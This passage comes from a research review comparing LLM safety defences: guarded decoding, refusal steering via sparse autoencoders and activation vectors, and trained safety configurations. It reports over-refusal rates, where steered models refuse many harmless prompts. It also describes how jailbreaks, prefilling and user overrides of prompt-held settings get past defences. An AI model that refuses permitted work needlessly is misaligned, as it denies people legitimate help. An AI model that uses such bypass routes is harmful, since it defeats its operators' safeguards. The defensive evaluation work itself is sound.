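Intervening only where the guard finds a problem preserves quality much better than intervening everywhere. Hu and colleagues tested this with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of an uncensored model from those of the main model. Applied to every token of Qwen2.5-7B at full strength, it reduced harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the replies almost never beat GPT-4o's on quality. When the same technique was used inside CARE, 4.57% of replies were harmful and 49.63% beat GPT-4o's. With self-criticism, 4.53% were harmful and 55.95% beat GPT-4o's.

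Buffering made users wait for an average of 57 tokens in total, including 40 before any text appeared. Larger buffers reduced harmful replies to about 1%, but the wait rose to 120 tokens and quality fell somewhat further. These token counts exclude the time that the guard model takes to run, and the guard has 13 billion parameters, more than the model it supervises.

Hu and colleagues tested CARE on harmful prompts without jailbreaks, so its figures measure harmful compliance rather than attack success. They measured general quality but did not run an over-refusal benchmark. The same guard triggers the corrections and grades the final replies, so a harmful reply that it misses counts as safe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that gets past the guard would trigger no intervention. If five correction attempts fail, the program lets the reply continue, but the researchers suggest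 a firm refusal at that point instead.

### Amplifying refusal inside the model

Adjusting activations also causes general damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Their sparse autoencoder describes each activation using 32 active features out of 24,576. They found fewer than 100 features that were active while the model refused one harmful request, and tested which of these increased refusals when amplified.

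The program then clamps the best feature, setting it to the same value for every prompt. Unlike adding a vector, which shifts the activations equally for every prompt, clamping erases any information the feature carried about a particular prompt.

The team tested single-turn requests from WildGuard, many of them jailbreaks, and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo on five harmful topics. MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

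| Setting | WildGuard: unsafe refused | WildGuard: safe refused | Crescendo success | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 55.92% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 29.36% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Clamp at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 42.74% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Clamp at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 32.58% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

Steering improved resistance to both kinds of attack, but much of the gain came from refusing more prompts overall, both safe and unsafe. On WildGuard, d′, which measures how well the model separates safe from unsafe prompts, fell as refusals increased, from about 1.8 without steering to 1.6 at a clamp of 10 and 1.3 at 12. Against Crescendo, an ordinary system prompt did about as well as the stronger clamp and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

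O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores. The steered model gave wrong answers, and on the multiple-choice test it chose option C far more often than any other. Amplifying a philosophy feature, which has no obvious connection to safety, could lower the scores even further. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its scores. The damage therefore seems to come from this steering method rather than from refusal itself. The autoencoder was small, and a larger one might offer more precise features.

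A method can help against one kind of attack and make another more likely to succeed. In one experiment, directing the model's attention towards the safety system prompt raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 91.60%, but it also raised the success rate of the Crescendo attack from 55.92% to 67.70%.

A plain refusal vector did less damage in a later test. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used a method they call Refusal Activation Steering. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B separately over about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts, took the difference, and added this vector at layer 20 during the first steps of the reply. Their printed formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, the reverse of the usual refusal direction. Since refusals rose, they presumably applied the vector with the opposite sign.

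They tested it on WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, all written in the style of jailbreaks:

| Setting | Attack success | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.9% | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Safety system prompt | 47.3% | 49.9% | 6.7% |
| Refusal Activation Steering | 31.3% | 68.6% | 7.1% |

The abstract reports a relative reduction of about 40% in attack success, or 20.6 percentage points in absolute terms. The published rates appear to use all 2,210 prompts as the denominator, so the success rate on the harmful prompts alone would be slightly higher.

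By these figures, d′ rises from about 1.5 to 2.0, more than a shift in the threshold alone would produce. The system prompt leaves d′ at 1.5. The improvement in sensitivity is uncertain, though, because the harmless set is small and over-refusal rose by only about four prompts. Borah and colleagues did not report tests of knowledge or mathematics, where O'Brien and colleagues found the largest hidden loss of performance. The vector worked best when the harmful intent was explicit and often failed on technical requests with a plausible harmless purpose.

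Both teams used existing attacks and benchmarks, so their results don't show how the steering would perform against an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

### What is known about trained conditioning

Developers of trained conditioning have mostly treated attacks as a risk to manage. In CoSA, where a model follows a written safety configuration, Zhang and colleagues warn that a user's message might alter the configuration or lead the model to reveal it.

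Zhang and colleagues call their models robust based on four general safety benchmarks, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score moved from 98.69 to 98.72 after training to follow configurations. This shows that the training did not weaken the model's ordinary safety. It is poor evidence about attacks on the configuration, because the benchmarks predate CoSA and were not designed to test whether a user can override a configuration. They expect that adding instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, would make their models more robust.

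Refusal tokens let an operator set a threshold on the model's predicted probability of refusal. Jain and colleagues assume that users of this method are not malicious. They warn that attackers could target the tokens directly, and they say API users should have no access to them. They measured refusal rates on ordinary harmful and borderline prompts. A threshold that works well on those prompts could still fail under a jailbreak that lowers the predicted probability of refusal.

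Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could attack models that read numerical settings from the prompt, but the warning does not include an estimate of how often such attacks would succeed. None of this evidence includes an attack success rate to compare with those for SafeDecoding or Refusal Activation Steering, so it does not show whether trained conditioning resists jailbreaks better or worse than those methods.

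### Who can change each setting

Where a setting is stored determines who can tamper with it:

| Where the setting is | Examples | A user of a hosted model | Someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | CoSA configurations, target rewards, preference weights | May imitate or override it | Can rewrite it |
| In the program on the server | SafeDecoding's α, steering coefficients, refusal-token thresholds | Cannot reach it through the prompt | Can change it or switch it off |

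A setting in the prompt is weaker because training determines whether the model prioritizes it over a conflicting user message. CoSA's review process controls who can submit a configuration, but not what users type afterwards.

A setting on the server avoids this problem because the program never reads it from the text, so no wording of a request can change it. But a user can still send a request that the defence fails to recognise, as happened when prefilling got past SafeDecoding with α unchanged. The advantage disappears if the provider lets customers choose the setting.

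Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls both the prompt and the program, so neither kind of setting restrains them. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone could use steering to amplify harmful behaviour, but they argue that this adds no new danger, because steering requires access to the weights and anyone with that access can already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Operators can therefore use these settings to manage a hosted model's users, but the settings do not safeguard a model that anyone can download.

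### Comparing methods at the same over-refusal rate

In Wang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 2 7B, SafeDecoding stopped every GCG attempt, while SSD let 6% through. SafeDecoding also refused more of the safe XSTest prompts, 28.4% against SSD's 20.8%. If they had made SSD strict enough to refuse as many safe prompts as SafeDecoding, fewer attacks might have succeeded. Comparing the methods at their default settings therefore doesn't separate how well each one detects attacks from how cautious its developers chose to make it.

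An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that method A separates disguised harmful prompts from borderline harmless ones with a d′ of 1, and method B does so with a d′ of 1.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the attack success rates are:

| Borderline harmless prompts refused | Attack success, method A | Attack success, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 41% |
| 30% | 32% | 16% |

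Method B is better in both rows. But if A's developers choose the 30% setting as their default and B's choose 10%, comparing the defaults gives 32% for A and 41% for B, so A looks better.

A fair test would apply every method to the same base model and adjust each one until the model refused the same share of harmless prompts, say 10%. The tester would vary α for SafeDecoding, the coefficient for steering, and the threshold for refusal tokens. CoSA is harder to match because a written policy has no numerical scale, so the tester would have to try several policies and use those that came closest to the target rate. Repeating the test at a few other refusal rates would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the rate chosen.

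The comparison also depends on which harmless prompts are used. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the model refused 18.10% of safe WildGuard prompts with the safety system prompt and 68.36% with the stronger clamp. On XSTest, it refused 55.2% with the system prompt and 45.6% with the clamp. If the two methods were adjusted to refuse equally often on one set, their refusal rates would differ widely on the other, so a tester should choose the set in advance and report the results on both.

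Borah and colleagues' comparison between steering and a system prompt comes closest to a matched test. The over-refusal rate was 7.1% with steering and 6.7% with the system prompt, a difference of about one prompt, while attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time with steering and 47.3% with the system prompt. At that level of over-refusal, steering was clearly the better defence against these attack prompts.

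The remaining weakness is that the prompts were fixed. Testing with attacks built for an undefended model shows whether those attacks still work after the defence changes the model's behaviour, but little about how the defence would hold up against an attacker who knows what has changed. SafeDecoding, for example, nearly eliminated the six attacks in its original evaluation but then had no effect on prefilling. A fair test would let attackers know how each defence works, give them the same time and computing resources against each one, and allow them to try to override any setting placed in the prompt. It would report the most successful attack as well as the average, because a real attacker can keep whichever works.

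The tester would also need to check the model's general ability and use more requests than many of these studies did. When an attack fails on all 50 requests, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. The GCG results of 0% for SafeDecoding and 6% for SSD differ by three requests, which is too few to rank the two methods even if their over-refusal rates had matched.
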